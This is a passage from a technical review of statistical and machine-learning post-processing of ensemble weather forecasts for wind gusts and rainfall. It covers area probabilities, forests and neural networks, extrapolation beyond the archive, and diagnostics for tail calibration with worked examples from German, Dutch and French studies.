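A national service has to choose one probability at which to warn many users. Hess suggests choosing it by the share of events detected and the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. No single threshold suits both the crane operator and someone whose protection costs half the possible loss. If the service publishes the probability alongside the warning, users can apply their own costs. Hess, Glashoff and Reichert (2015) had this use in mind in *The Ensemble-MOS of Deutscher Wetterdienst*.

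When forecasts are updated frequently, a warning can switch on and off if the probability is close to the chosen level. Felsberg and colleagues smooth the warnings across successive forecasts to limit these changes. The smoothing also increased the share of events detected, but this is an improvement only if it does not add too many false alarms.

### Point and area probabilities

The crane operator needs the probability at one place, while a regional fire service needs the probability that a damaging gust will occur somewhere in its area. Kriesche (2015) calls the latter an area probability and notes that the usual methods at DWD and other services estimate point probabilities.

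The probability of a damaging gust somewhere in an area is at least as high as the highest probability at any single point in it. For a fixed set of places, it is at most the sum of their probabilities. If ten towns each have a 3% chance of a damaging gust, the chance that at least one is hit can be anywhere from 3% to 30%, depending on how often the gusts occur together. A fire service that prepares when this chance reaches 5% cannot tell from the ten separate forecasts whether to prepare.

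An ensemble contains some of the missing information. The raw area probability is the fraction of members that forecast a gust above the threshold at one or more points in the area. Suppose each of 20 members has one damaging thunderstorm gust in the region, each in a different grid box. The raw probability is then at most 5% in any single box, but 100% for the region.

These counts still contain the model's errors. Hess describes cases where the raw area probability of rain was 100% but none fell. Calibrating area probabilities requires observations of whole areas, which radar provides for rain. In Germany, a given station records more than 25 mm of rain in an hour about once every 4.3 years. Within 40 km of a station, radar detects such rain over at least 1% of the area about once every 4.3 months. If the definition requires 5% of the area, the interval is about 4.3 years, because intense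 showers are small. An area probability is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster states the size of the area and how much of it must exceed the threshold.

DWD trained its Radar Maxima product on the 5% definition. In 2024, its forecasts of more than 5 mm in an hour were better than climatology up to the longest lead time of 21 hours, while the raw point forecasts had little skill beyond 12 hours. Part of this gain comes from predicting an easier event, and Hess could not separate that part from the effect of calibration. Probabilities above 5% were still too high, but some forecasters complained that calibration had lowered the probabilities too much.

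Area probabilities are harder to calibrate for gusts because the measurements come from scattered stations. The strongest gust in a region usually falls between stations, so probabilities calibrated to the highest station reading would be too low for the whole region.

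## Machine-learning methods for gust post-processing

EMOS and logistic regression usually use a few predictors and assume that their effects are linear. But a weather model also forecasts temperature, cloud, radiation and the wind aloft, and their effect on gusts can depend on the hour, the season and the station. Machine-learning methods can learn such relationships from the archive without a developer specifying them. These methods differ in how they form predictive distributions, and the differences matter most for gusts stronger than any in the archive.

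### Forests and isotonic regression

A decision tree sorts past cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ensemble-mean gust is above 15 m/s. At each step, the algorithm chooses the question that makes the observations within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible. The same questions then assign a new forecast to a final group, called a leaf, of similar past cases.

A random forest consists of many trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the cases, and each question comes from a random subset of the predictors. A quantile regression forest keeps all the observations in the leaves and combines them into a distribution:

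F(y | x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · 1{Yᵢ ≤ y}

x is the set of predictors for the new forecast, and the Yᵢ are the past observations. The weight wᵢ(x) is large if observation i often shares a leaf with the new forecast, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a forest has two trees. The new forecast falls in a leaf with gusts of 18, 20, 23 and 26 m/s in the first tree, and in a leaf with gusts of 20, 22, 23, 24 and 27 m/s in the second. Each gust in the first leaf has a weight of 1/8 and each in the second 1/10, so the chance of exceeding 25 m/s is 1/8 + 1/10, or 22.5%.

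Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of exceeding a threshold. With a single predictor, the algorithm sorts past cases by their forecast and marks each one 1 if the observation exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Wherever these values fall as the forecast rises, it averages neighbouring cases until the decrease disappears. For example, the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become the probabilities 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Repeating this at every threshold gives a full distribution, and the developer doesn't have to choose a distribution family.

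### Neural networks

A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights to improve the average score. Rasp and Lerch (2018) introduced the distributional regression network in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*. Its outputs are the parameters of a predictive distribution, so it is essentially EMOS with a network in place of the two linear formulas. For gusts, Schulz and Lerch used a logistic distribution truncated at zero, so the network outputs a location and a scale for each forecast.

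One network serves all stations. It accounts for local differences with a station embedding, a short list of numbers for each station that training adjusts along with the network's weights. The network can therefore learn a general relationship from every station's data and still correct the forecasts for each station differently.

Two other kinds of network do not need a distribution family. A Bernstein quantile network outputs the coefficients α₀ to α_d of a quantile function:

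Q(τ) = Σ αₗ · C(d, l) · τˡ · (1 − τ)^(d−l), for l = 0 to d

Q(0.9) is the gust speed that the observation has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and C(d, l) is a binomial coefficient. The coefficients never decrease from α₀ to α_d, which keeps the quantiles in order. Schulz and Lerch used d = 12. Their histogram estimation network divides the range of gust speeds into 20 bins, outputs a probability for each bin, and spreads that probability evenly within the bin.

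Neural networks start training from random weights, so repeated runs give somewhat different forecasts, whose tails can differ in calibration. Schulz and Lerch trained each network ten times and averaged the results.

### Eight methods at 175 German stations

Schulz and Lerch compared eight methods on forecasts from the German regional ensemble, COSMO-DE, for lead times up to 21 hours. They trained the methods on data from December 2010 to the end of 2015 and tested them on 2016. Three methods used only the gust forecasts, while the other five could use 61 forecast variables, including the gusts. One of these five was boosted EMOS, which starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one that improves the fit most. As a result, many coefficients stay at zero, and their predictors are left out of the model.

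The table gives the CRPS and the average width of the prediction intervals, both in m/s. The intervals should contain about 90.5% of the observations.

| Method | Added variables | CRPS | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | – | 1.72 | 10.73 | 91.6% |
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.33 | 2.85 | 47.9% |
| EMOS | no | 0.95 | 5.94 | 92.5% |
| Member-by-member | no | 0.97 | 6.10 | 90.8% |
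| Isotonic regression | no | 0.98 | 4.72 | 84.0% |
| Boosted EMOS | yes | 0.88 | 5.24 | 91.0% |
| Quantile regression forest | yes | 0.87 | 5.41 | 91.4% |
| Distributional network | yes | 0.84 | 5.05 | 91.5% |
| Quantile network | yes | 0.84 | 4.94 | 90.4% |
| Histogram network | yes | 0.86 | 5.07 | 90.2% |

Simple EMOS achieved most of the improvement, lowering the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 29%, compared with 37% for the best networks. The 7% improvement from EMOS to boosted EMOS is the best estimate of the added variables' contribution, because both methods fit a logistic distribution separately at each station. The distributional network gained another 5%, which could come from modeling nonlinear relationships or from pooling the stations.

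A network had the best score at 162 of the 175 stations, and most of the exceptions were in mountains or on the coast. The gust forecasts were the most important input to the networks, followed by information about the station. Solar radiation also helped, probably because the weather model does poorly in the evening, when the ground cools and turbulence dies down. The ensemble's spread in gust speed was unimportant for the distributional network, much as Hess had found with regression.

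For gusts above 25 m/s, the raw ensemble was no better than climatology. All eight methods still had positive skill, but their skill declined above 30 m/s, especially for boosted EMOS and the quantile forest. A single test year contains few gusts that strong, so the ranking of the methods at those speeds is uncertain.

### Studies since 2021

In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) tested the networks against DWD's Ensemble-MOS at 170 stations. The main test used 2020 data and the lowest warning level, 12.9 m/s. The networks had better Brier scores except in the first few hours, when Ensemble-MOS benefited from the latest observations. With the three latest gust readings as extra predictors, the distributional network slightly outperformed Ensemble-MOS in those hours too. Most of the networks' advantage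 came from separating windy cases from calm ones more clearly, and little came from better calibration.

The ranking stayed mostly the same at higher warning levels, although there were few events. The distributional and quantile networks performed almost equally well even there, so dropping the logistic family brought no measurable benefit.

Better inputs can help as much as a more complex method. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) presents an archive of the German ensemble from 2010 to 2023 and uses it to test two versions of boosted EMOS. For gusts 12 hours ahead, the CRPS was 1.120 m/s for the raw ensemble, 0.972 for EMOS and 0.928 for boosted EMOS with 55 forecast variables. Adding averages and standard deviations over the surrounding grid points lowered it by another 5%, to 0.878, about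 the same gain as replacing boosted EMOS with a network in the earlier comparison. The surrounding grid points helped particularly at several stations on the North Sea coast, where the other added variables had not improved on EMOS.

A network can also directly forecast the probability of exceeding a threshold, as logistic regression does. Primo and colleagues expected models built for one threshold to forecast its exceedance better than models of the whole distribution. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, found the opposite when they trained the same type of network both ways to forecast wind speed and hourly rain in south-eastern France one to six hours ahead. The relative advantage of training on the full distribution grew as exceedances became rarer.

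Their explanation is that turning observations into zeros and ones discards information. Suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution of known width, and the weather changes only its mean. For an event with a probability of 1%, a yes-or-no record then contains about 7% of the information about the mean that the measurements contain. For a probability of 0.1%, it contains about 1%. The measurements help this much because the tail moves with the rest of the distribution. If severe gusts come from a process that does not occur on ordinary days, most of that advantage disappears. Baggio and Muzy found little difference between reasonable distribution families, but their data covered only three years, which is too short to test the far tail.

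### Beyond the strongest gust in the archive

A quantile forest weights past observations, so it gives no probability to any value above the highest one in its training data. Isotonic regression has the same limitation. In the German comparison, Schulz and Lerch fitted both methods separately for each station and lead time. Since all the forecasts started at midnight UTC, each lead time fell at a fixed hour of the day, and neither method could give any probability to a gust stronger than the strongest one recorded at that station and hour in about five years.

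If all years were alike, each station would have a one in six chance of exceeding this limit in the following year, so at any given lead time about 29 of the 175 stations would record a gust to which these methods had given zero probability. The actual number was probably lower because gusts in 2016 were generally weaker than usual, which made the test easier for both methods.

Forests also stop responding to the ensemble mean above their highest split on it. If that split is at 25 m/s, a forest gives ensemble means of 26 and 35 m/s the same predictive distribution when the other predictors are equal.

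Neural networks can also restrict the upper tail of the forecast. A histogram network gives zero probability to gusts beyond its last bin. A quantile network cannot forecast gusts above its highest coefficient, Q(1) = α_d. This ceiling can be above every gust in the archive, but the tail just below it is very short. With d = 12 and highest coefficients of 22, 25 and 32 m/s, the 99th percentile is already 31.2 m/s, which leaves only 0.8 m/s for the highest 1% of the distribution. Schulz and Lerch trained the network on the quantiles from 1% to 99%, so the training score does not directly evaluate the forecast above the 99th percentile.

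A distributional network can give a positive probability to any gust, but as with EMOS, the assumed family determines how quickly that probability falls as gusts get stronger. The network can change the location and scale from day to day, but a logistic tail stays exponential. A developer can choose another family, such as the GEV that Leclerc and colleagues used, but the shape of its tail must then be estimated or fixed in advance.

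### Forests with fitted tails

One repair is to fit a smooth distribution to the output of the forest. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, did this for six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations. They used an extended generalised Pareto distribution, which for wet cases is

F(y) = [1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)]^κ

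The exponent κ adjusts the distribution of light rain, and ξ determines the tail, as in the ordinary GPD. For each forecast, the method calculates three weighted averages from the forest's distribution and uses them to solve for κ, σ and ξ. The fitted distribution extends beyond the highest observation.

The CRPS was 0.469 mm for the raw ensemble, 0.422 for the best EMOS version, 0.421 for the quantile forest and 0.414 for the forest with the fitted tail. For rain above 15 mm, the fitted tails gave a better balance of hits and false alarms. Taillardat and colleagues did not assess reliability for extremes because there were too few cases, so the results suggest that the method detects heavy rain better but don't show that its probabilities are accurate. The method fits ξ to the whole forest distribution, so ordinary rain still influences the tail.

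Météo-France uses a forest with this kind of tail for its operational rainfall forecasts. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) describes two operational safeguards. The fitted tail applies only when the forest already gives a large enough probability of exceeding certain levels, and it replaces only the quantiles it would raise. These rules protect ordinary forecasts, but they can only make the tail heavier.

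*Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) fits a GPD directly to the excesses over a high threshold, weighting each past excess by its forest weight. This keeps ordinary values out of the tail fit but leaves little data. If the weights are spread evenly over 200 past cases and the threshold is their 90th percentile, only 20 excesses remain, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. That is twice the error from 15 years of daily peak gusts at one station. The method did well in simulations, but its real-data example used US wages, so its value for gusts is untested.

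### Extreme gusts in the Netherlands

The Dutch weather service, KNMI, has tested random forests for forecasting extreme gusts. In *Improving MOS Random Forests for Post-processing Extreme Wind Gust Forecasts*, François, Kivril and colleagues (2024) compared three types. The first reuses past observations, so it cannot predict gusts stronger than those in its archive. The second is the distributional forest, introduced for rain in *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain* (2018), which estimates the parameters of a distribution from similar past cases. The distribution's tail can extend past the archive, but its parameters stop changing once a forecast exceeds the trees' highest split point. The third, the MOS forest, fits a regression on the ensemble mean in each leaf, so a forecast of 35 m/s still gives a distribution of stronger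 gusts than one of 26 m/s.

François and colleagues started with a MOS forest that used truncated normal distributions. In leaves with high gust forecasts, they switched to a truncated GEV, added the ensemble's 90th percentile as a predictor, or did both. They used ECMWF forecasts of six-hour peak gusts, 30 hours ahead, at 37 stations, training on data from 2018 to 2021 and testing on data from 2022.

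The forests improved on the raw ensemble's overall CRPS, but the raw ensemble still scored best at a third of the stations on the part of the CRPS above 21 m/s (about the 97.5th percentile). The MOS forests did better along the coast, and switching improved on the plain version at 9 of 12 stations. But the raw ensemble generally had better Brier scores at 21 m/s, and results at 23 m/s were mixed. KNMI's abstract on the related work, *Improving Distributional Regression Forests for Post-processing Extreme Wind Gust Forecasts* (2024), also concludes that raw forecasts of extremes are still hard to beat.

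This differs from the German result, where every method outperformed the raw ensemble at high thresholds. The Dutch test had a shorter archive, a different weather model and longer lead times, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

The same weakness appeared in forecasts of Storm Poly on 5 July 2023. Kıvrıl, François and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Post-Processing for Wind Gust and Precipitation Extremes*, report that KNMI's pre-operational models initially did worse than the raw forecasts for this storm. One storm is weak evidence, because a correction that rightly lowers most forecasts of strong gusts will score badly when strong gusts do occur. The 2022 test avoids this problem because it covered many forecasts.

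Kıvrıl and colleagues proposed modelling the forecast errors to improve storm forecasts without making ordinary ones worse. François and colleagues also suggested fitting the difference between the observation and the forecast, which would let even a quantile forest predict gusts above the archive's maximum. If the ensemble mean is 32 m/s and errors in similar past cases ranged from −6 to +4 m/s, the predicted distribution runs from 26 to 36 m/s, even if no past gust exceeded 30 m/s. The method assumes that errors in the strongest storms resemble those in weaker ones.

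KNMI later used neural networks. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* started from the problem that linear EMOS, or even climatology, typically outperforms such networks for extreme wind speeds.

### When to use a simpler model

A neural network is the better choice when there is a long archive of data pooled across stations, at least for ordinary gusts and the lower warning levels. Its extra flexibility may not help when the archive contains few severe events. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) found that a distributional network gave better wind-speed forecasts at medium speeds and when the raw ensemble's error was small, while one version of EMOS did particularly well when that error was large.

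Caution is also needed at new stations, because a network with station embeddings has learned nothing about places missing from its training data. In the 2026 study, some post-processing methods had larger errors than the raw ensemble at such places.

Simple models are also easier to refit after a change in the weather model. Primo and colleagues had an average of 585 cases per EMOS fit from the period between DWD's change of grid in May 2018 and the end of 2019. EMOS did better with these recent cases than with a longer archive and predictors marking the model version, while the networks did slightly better with the longer archive and markers. When DWD replaced the whole weather model in February 2021, the networks again did slightly better with older data included. But they already had 16 months of data from the new model, so we can learn little from this test about the first weeks after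 an upgrade.

The archive test by Lerch and colleagues gives some evidence about that period. They trained on data up to the end of 2020 and tested mostly on forecasts from the new model, without refitting. Boosted EMOS still outperformed simple EMOS, although Hess warns that regressions with many predictors are more vulnerable to upgrades. This is reassuring for average gusts, but a change to the gust formula, like the one DWD made in July 2024, could affect the forecasts more directly.

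## Checking whether forecast probabilities are reliable in the tail

If a forecast gives a 7% chance that a gust will exceed a threshold, one outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. Even if the gust exceeds the threshold, the forecast may still have been correct, because this should happen after 7% of such forecasts. A developer can only check calibration by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, and rare events require a very large number of forecasts.

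### Reliability diagrams

The usual check for a single threshold, such as 25 m/s, is a reliability diagram. The developer sorts past forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, then plots the observed frequency of exceedances in each group against the group's average forecast probability. For calibrated forecasts, the points lie near the diagonal. If a group of 200 forecasts averages 10% and the threshold is exceeded in 30 cases, the observed frequency is 15%. The point is above the diagonal, so the forecast probabilities were too low.

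Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, used reliability diagrams to compare two ways of combining hourly rain forecasts for the United States. The simpler method drew each hour's rain independently, ignoring that wet hours tend to cluster. When it gave about a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm, 12 hours ahead, that much rain fell only about 77% of the time. When a neural network that accounted for the links between hours gave the same probability, that much rain fell about 90% of the time. Relabelling 90% as 77% would also have calibrated the simpler method, but it could then hardly ever have forecast a probability much above 77%.

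A reliability diagram can change with how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same 86 daily EMOS forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, three times, with 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width. The three diagrams looked very different, and only the one with 10 groups had a sharp spike near a forecast of 25%.

For rare events, wide groups can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of a severe gust on 1,000 days and a 9% chance on another 1,000, but the true chance is 5% on all of them. A group covering 0 to 10% has an average forecast of 5% and an observed frequency of about 5%, so its point is close to the diagonal even though every forecast is off by 4 percentage points.

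Dimitriadis and colleagues' CORP method forms the groups automatically. It applies isotonic regression to the forecast probabilities and their outcomes, so that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The diagram plots these frequencies against the original probabilities, and each flat stretch is one group. At Niamey, it rained on 12.5% of days in the group with raw ECMWF probabilities between 17% and 38%, and on 48% of days in the group between 40% and 81%. The method assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event, which is reasonable for most forecasts and prevents artificial spikes.

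Miscalibration can be measured with the same regression, as the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones. For the raw ensemble at Niamey, the difference was 0.266 − 0.200 = 0.066, compared with 0.018 for EMOS. Always forecasting the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.244. The raw ensemble therefore contained useful information, but was so miscalibrated that it scored worse than this constant forecast. The recalibrated score is somewhat optimistic, because the regression was fitted to the same 86 days. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the approach from event probabilities to other forecast quantities, such as quantiles.

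A reliability diagram can help users as well as developers. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the example of a user who should act when the chance of an event reaches 40%. One automated product gave probabilities that were too low, so this user should have acted when the product showed about 23%.

Even calibrated forecasts give points away from the diagonal, because the number of events varies by chance. Forecasters can estimate this variation by drawing random outcomes from the forecast probabilities many times and redrawing the diagram each time. The redrawn diagrams give a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows how far points are likely to stray if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, if 200 independent forecasts all correctly give a 1% chance, between 0 and 4 exceedances will follow about 95% of the time, so an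 observed frequency from 0 to 2% is compatible with a forecast of 1%. A confidence band instead surrounds the estimated curve and shows the uncertainty in the true frequencies.

### Rank and PIT histograms

A developer can use a rank histogram to check a whole ensemble rather than one threshold. The forecasts from 20 members divide the range of gust speeds into 21 intervals, and the histogram shows how often the observation falls in each. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, it is equally likely to fall in any interval, so the histogram is roughly flat.

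Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, describes the typical ways a rank histogram departs from flatness. A U shape indicates too little spread in the ensemble, because too many observations fall near or beyond its edges. A peak in the middle indicates too much spread. A slope indicates bias. If the observation is too often among the highest ranks, the forecasts are too low.

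In the raw ensemble of German gust forecasts that Schulz and Lerch studied, 52% of the observations fell in the two end ranks, compared with an expected 2 in 21 (9.5%).

For a continuous predictive distribution, the rank is replaced by the probability integral transform (PIT), F(Y), which is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. For example, if a gust of 23 m/s follows the 21 m/s ensemble forecast, its PIT value under the normal EMOS distribution is 0.77. A PIT histogram has the same typical shapes as a rank histogram. An ensemble's distribution function jumps at each member, so developers usually pick a random PIT value within the jump, which also lets them compare ensembles of different sizes.

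A histogram's shape can mislead when the data mix different situations. If forecasts have the right spread but are too low at half the stations and too high at the other half, the pooled histogram is U-shaped, just as it would be if the forecasts were underdispersed. Widening every forecast would be the wrong correction.

### Errors that cancel in a flat histogram

A forecast is probabilistically calibrated if its PIT is uniform:

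P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u, for every u between 0 and 1

Prediction intervals then have the right coverage, so a 90% interval contains 90% of observations. This is an average over all forecasts. Autocalibration is stricter, because it applies to each issued F separately:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y), for every y

Autocalibration is much closer to what a user needs than a flat PIT histogram is, but it is hard to test because a forecaster seldom issues exactly the same distribution twice. Most developers check the histogram instead.

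Gneiting and colleagues invented an "unfocused forecaster" to show how much this check can miss. As in their earlier example, the outcome is normal with variance 1 and a mean μ that changes daily. The forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted up or down by 1, depending on a coin toss.

A PIT histogram can be flat even when every forecast is wrong. In this example, a coin toss decides whether each forecast is too high or too low. After heads, the forecast's 90th percentile is too high, and 97.4% of outcomes fall below it. After tails, it is too low, and only 82.6% do. The average is exactly 90%, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other percentile, which keeps the histogram flat.

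Each day, a user sees only one of the two forecasts. The true chance of an outcome more than 2 above μ is 2.3%, but the forecaster gives 9.1% after heads and 1.2% after tails. A user who should take precautions when the chance is at least 5% would therefore take them unnecessarily whenever the coin lands heads, which is half of all days.

### Tail calibration

An ordinary PIT histogram also gives little information about the tail. If each of its ten bars covers a tenth of the forecast distribution, every gust above the forecast's 90th percentile lands in the last bar. That bar can have the right height even if the forecast badly underestimates the strongest of those gusts.

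Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore split the probability of an extreme event into two parts. For a threshold t and an excess x,

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) · P(Y > t + x | Y > t)

The first factor is the chance of an exceedance, and the second describes how large it is if it occurs. A forecast splits in the same way:

1 − F(t + x) = [1 − F(t)] · [1 − F(t + x)]/[1 − F(t)]

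For the 21 m/s ensemble forecast, a normal distribution gave a 6.8% chance of exceeding 25 m/s and a Gumbel distribution gave 8.0%. If a gust does exceed 25 m/s, its chance of also exceeding 30 m/s is about 0.6% under the normal distribution and 10% under the Gumbel. The two distributions give similar probabilities of exceeding 25 m/s, but their conditional probabilities of exceeding 30 m/s differ 16-fold, so a developer has to check both.

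The occurrence ratio checks the first factor. It divides the number of observed exceedances by the number that the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = Σ 1{yᵢ > t} / Σ [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

A ratio above 1 means the forecast probabilities were too low on average. The unfocused forecaster fails this check despite its flat PIT histogram. Outcomes above 3 occur on 1.7% of days, while its average forecast probability for them is 2.9%, so the ratio is 0.59.

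The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts using an EMOS model with a normal distribution. Its PIT histogram suggested good calibration. But three days ahead, its occurrence ratio was 0.89 for temperatures above the local 90th percentile and only 0.72 for record highs, so the forecasts implied about 39% more records than occurred. The raw ensemble had the opposite error, with ratios of 1.14 and 1.48. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution's tail was too heavy for record heat, although it is lighter than the tails developers often use for gusts.

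To check the second factor, the developer takes only the cases in which the observation y exceeded t and calculates the excess PIT:

excess PIT = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If F(t) = 0.98 and F(y) = 0.99, the excess PIT is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the observation is at the median of the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. If that part has the right shape, the excess PIT values are uniform. The tail is too light if the values bunch near 1, because exceedances were larger than forecast, and too heavy if they bunch near 0.

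The ordinary probability integral transform (PIT) would be misleading if applied only to observations that exceed a threshold t. If the forecast distribution F has F(t) = 0.98, every exceedance has a PIT value above 0.98, however good the forecast is. The excess PIT avoids this problem by comparing the observation with the forecast distribution conditional on an exceedance.

It also solves a problem of scale that arises when comparing the forecast and actual chances that an exceedance passes the threshold by a fixed amount, such as 5 m/s. For tails that fall faster than an exponential, both chances approach zero as the threshold rises, so their difference does too, even if one is a hundred times the other.

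A forecast is tail calibrated if its occurrence ratio is 1 and its excess PIT values are uniform. Allen and colleagues define this in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible value of Y. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, apply the same two conditions at a fixed threshold, as is necessary with a finite archive.

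### Why both conditions are needed

Suppose a forecaster halves the correct probability of exceeding each wind speed from 25 m/s upward. The excess PIT values remain uniform because the halving cancels, but wind speeds exceed 25 m/s twice as often as forecast, which only the occurrence ratio shows.

A forecaster can also predict the right number of exceedances while issuing the wrong distributions on individual days. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed forecaster" whose distributions are those of a good forecaster, shuffled between days. The average exceedance probability is correct at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But the largest outcomes come from days when the true distribution has a long tail, and on those days the forecaster usually issues a much shorter one. As the threshold rises, the excess PIT values therefore all move towards 1.

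The combined ratio puts both conditions in a single plot. For each u between 0 and 1,

R(u) = (number of exceedances with excess PIT ≤ u) / Σ [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

If forecasts are tail calibrated, R(u) is close to u. R(1) equals the occurrence ratio, but at smaller u, errors in the frequency and size of exceedances can cancel. For example, if the forecasts imply 10 exceedances but 15 occur, and only 5 of these have an excess PIT of 0.5 or less, then R(0.5) is 5/10. This lies on the diagonal, although the exceedances were both too frequent and too large. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues prefer to plot the occurrence ratio multiplied by the quantiles of the excess PIT. Exceedances that are too frequent or too large both raise this curve, so the two errors cannot cancel.

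Autocalibration implies probabilistic calibration and, under some technical conditions, tail calibration. Probabilistic calibration and tail calibration do not imply each other. For example, the unfocused forecaster is probabilistically calibrated but not tail calibrated, while a forecast that is correct above 25 m/s and wrong below it is tail calibrated but not probabilistically calibrated.

Forecasts can be tail calibrated even when their individual probabilities are wrong, because the errors can cancel. Suppose the outcome has an exponential tail and a forecaster makes every exceedance probability 50% too high on half the days and 50% too low on the others. The average probability is right, and the excess PIT values are uniform because the shape of the tail is also right. When the true chance of a damaging gust is 8%, this forecaster says 12% or 4%. A crane operator who secures the crane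 when the forecast probability reaches 5% would leave it unsecured on half of those days.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) distinguishes being correct on average from the stronger condition that exceedances occur with the right frequency at each forecast probability. A reliability diagram for the threshold tests this stronger condition, so it can catch errors that the occurrence ratio misses. The developer can also calculate the ratio and the excess PIT values separately for groups that can be defined before the event, such as coastal stations or days with forecast convection. A forecast that passes in every group is much more trustworthy, but each group contains fewer exceedances.

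A correct climatological forecast would pass all these checks on the pooled data and fail only after the developer separated windy days from calm ones.

### A test on European rainfall

Allen and colleagues applied these diagnostics to one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The data cover 2017 and 2018 and contain 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so about 2,400, 800 and 400 observations should exceed them.

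The study compared four forecasts. The first was the raw 51-member ECMWF ensemble, and the second was a smoothed version that used a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The other two were EMOS models, one with a logistic distribution and one with a GEV distribution. Both EMOS models were trained to minimise the CRPS on 20 years of reforecasts, and both assigned all the probability below zero to dry weather.

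By the usual criteria, the two EMOS models were almost equally good. Both were far better calibrated than the raw ensemble, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV version's. Choosing by CRPS would therefore have favored the logistic version, even though its forecasts were badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because their tails were too light. The GEV forecasts stayed close to the diagonal in the combined plot at all three thresholds.

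The raw ensemble was also badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. Smoothing the ensemble improved calibration in the tail but worsened it overall.

Allen and colleagues tested the two conditions separately, using a binomial test for the number of exceedances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the uniformity of the excess PIT. At 10 and 15 mm, both tests gave p-values of practically zero for every method except the GEV. The GEV results were mixed:

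| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for excess PIT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, one of the two tests rejects the GEV forecasts at every threshold. Allen and colleagues nevertheless call these forecasts tail calibrated, which seems too generous. The results support the weaker claim that the GEV's tail was much better than the logistic one. The high p-value at 15 mm is only weak evidence of a correct tail, because a given error is harder to detect with 400 exceedances than with 2,400.

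With the same threshold everywhere, wet stations supply most of the exceedances. Allen and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a high percentile of each station's own climate as the threshold, and the number of exceedances matched the forecasts better. They describe the excess PIT values differently in the main text and an appendix. In the main text, they report similar conclusions for both kinds of threshold. In the appendix, they write that the values were not uniform for any of three methods with either kind of threshold, and that the tails of the post-processed forecasts were too light. They do not say there whether the three methods include the GEV.

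Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues tested simple parametric models, distributional networks and generative networks on British wind speeds. None of them, including the more flexible models, was tail calibrated.

### How many exceedances a check needs

Suppose an archive contains 2,000 independent forecasts, each of which gives a 1 in 200 chance of an exceedance. If the forecasts are right, the expected number of exceedances is 10, with a standard error of

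√(2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 3.2

Suppose an archive holds 2,000 independent forecasts that each give a 0.5% probability of exceeding a threshold. If that probability is correct, the expected number of exceedances is 10, but about 96% of such archives would contain between 4 and 16. The occurrence ratio, which is the observed number divided by the expected number, could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 by chance. If the true probability were 0.75%, an average of 15 exceedances would occur, and the count would still fall between 4 and 16 about two-thirds of the time, so the check would usually miss an error large enough to matter to many users.

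The standard error falls to a tenth of the expected number of exceedances when that number is about 100, which takes 20,000 forecasts. With one forecast a day at a single station, collecting that many takes about 55 years.

The excess PIT is even harder to check, because it uses only the exceedances. With ten exceedances, a ten-bar histogram has an average of one value per bar, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects uniformity at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the observed and expected distribution functions exceeds 0.41. With 400 exceedances, a gap of 0.07 is enough.

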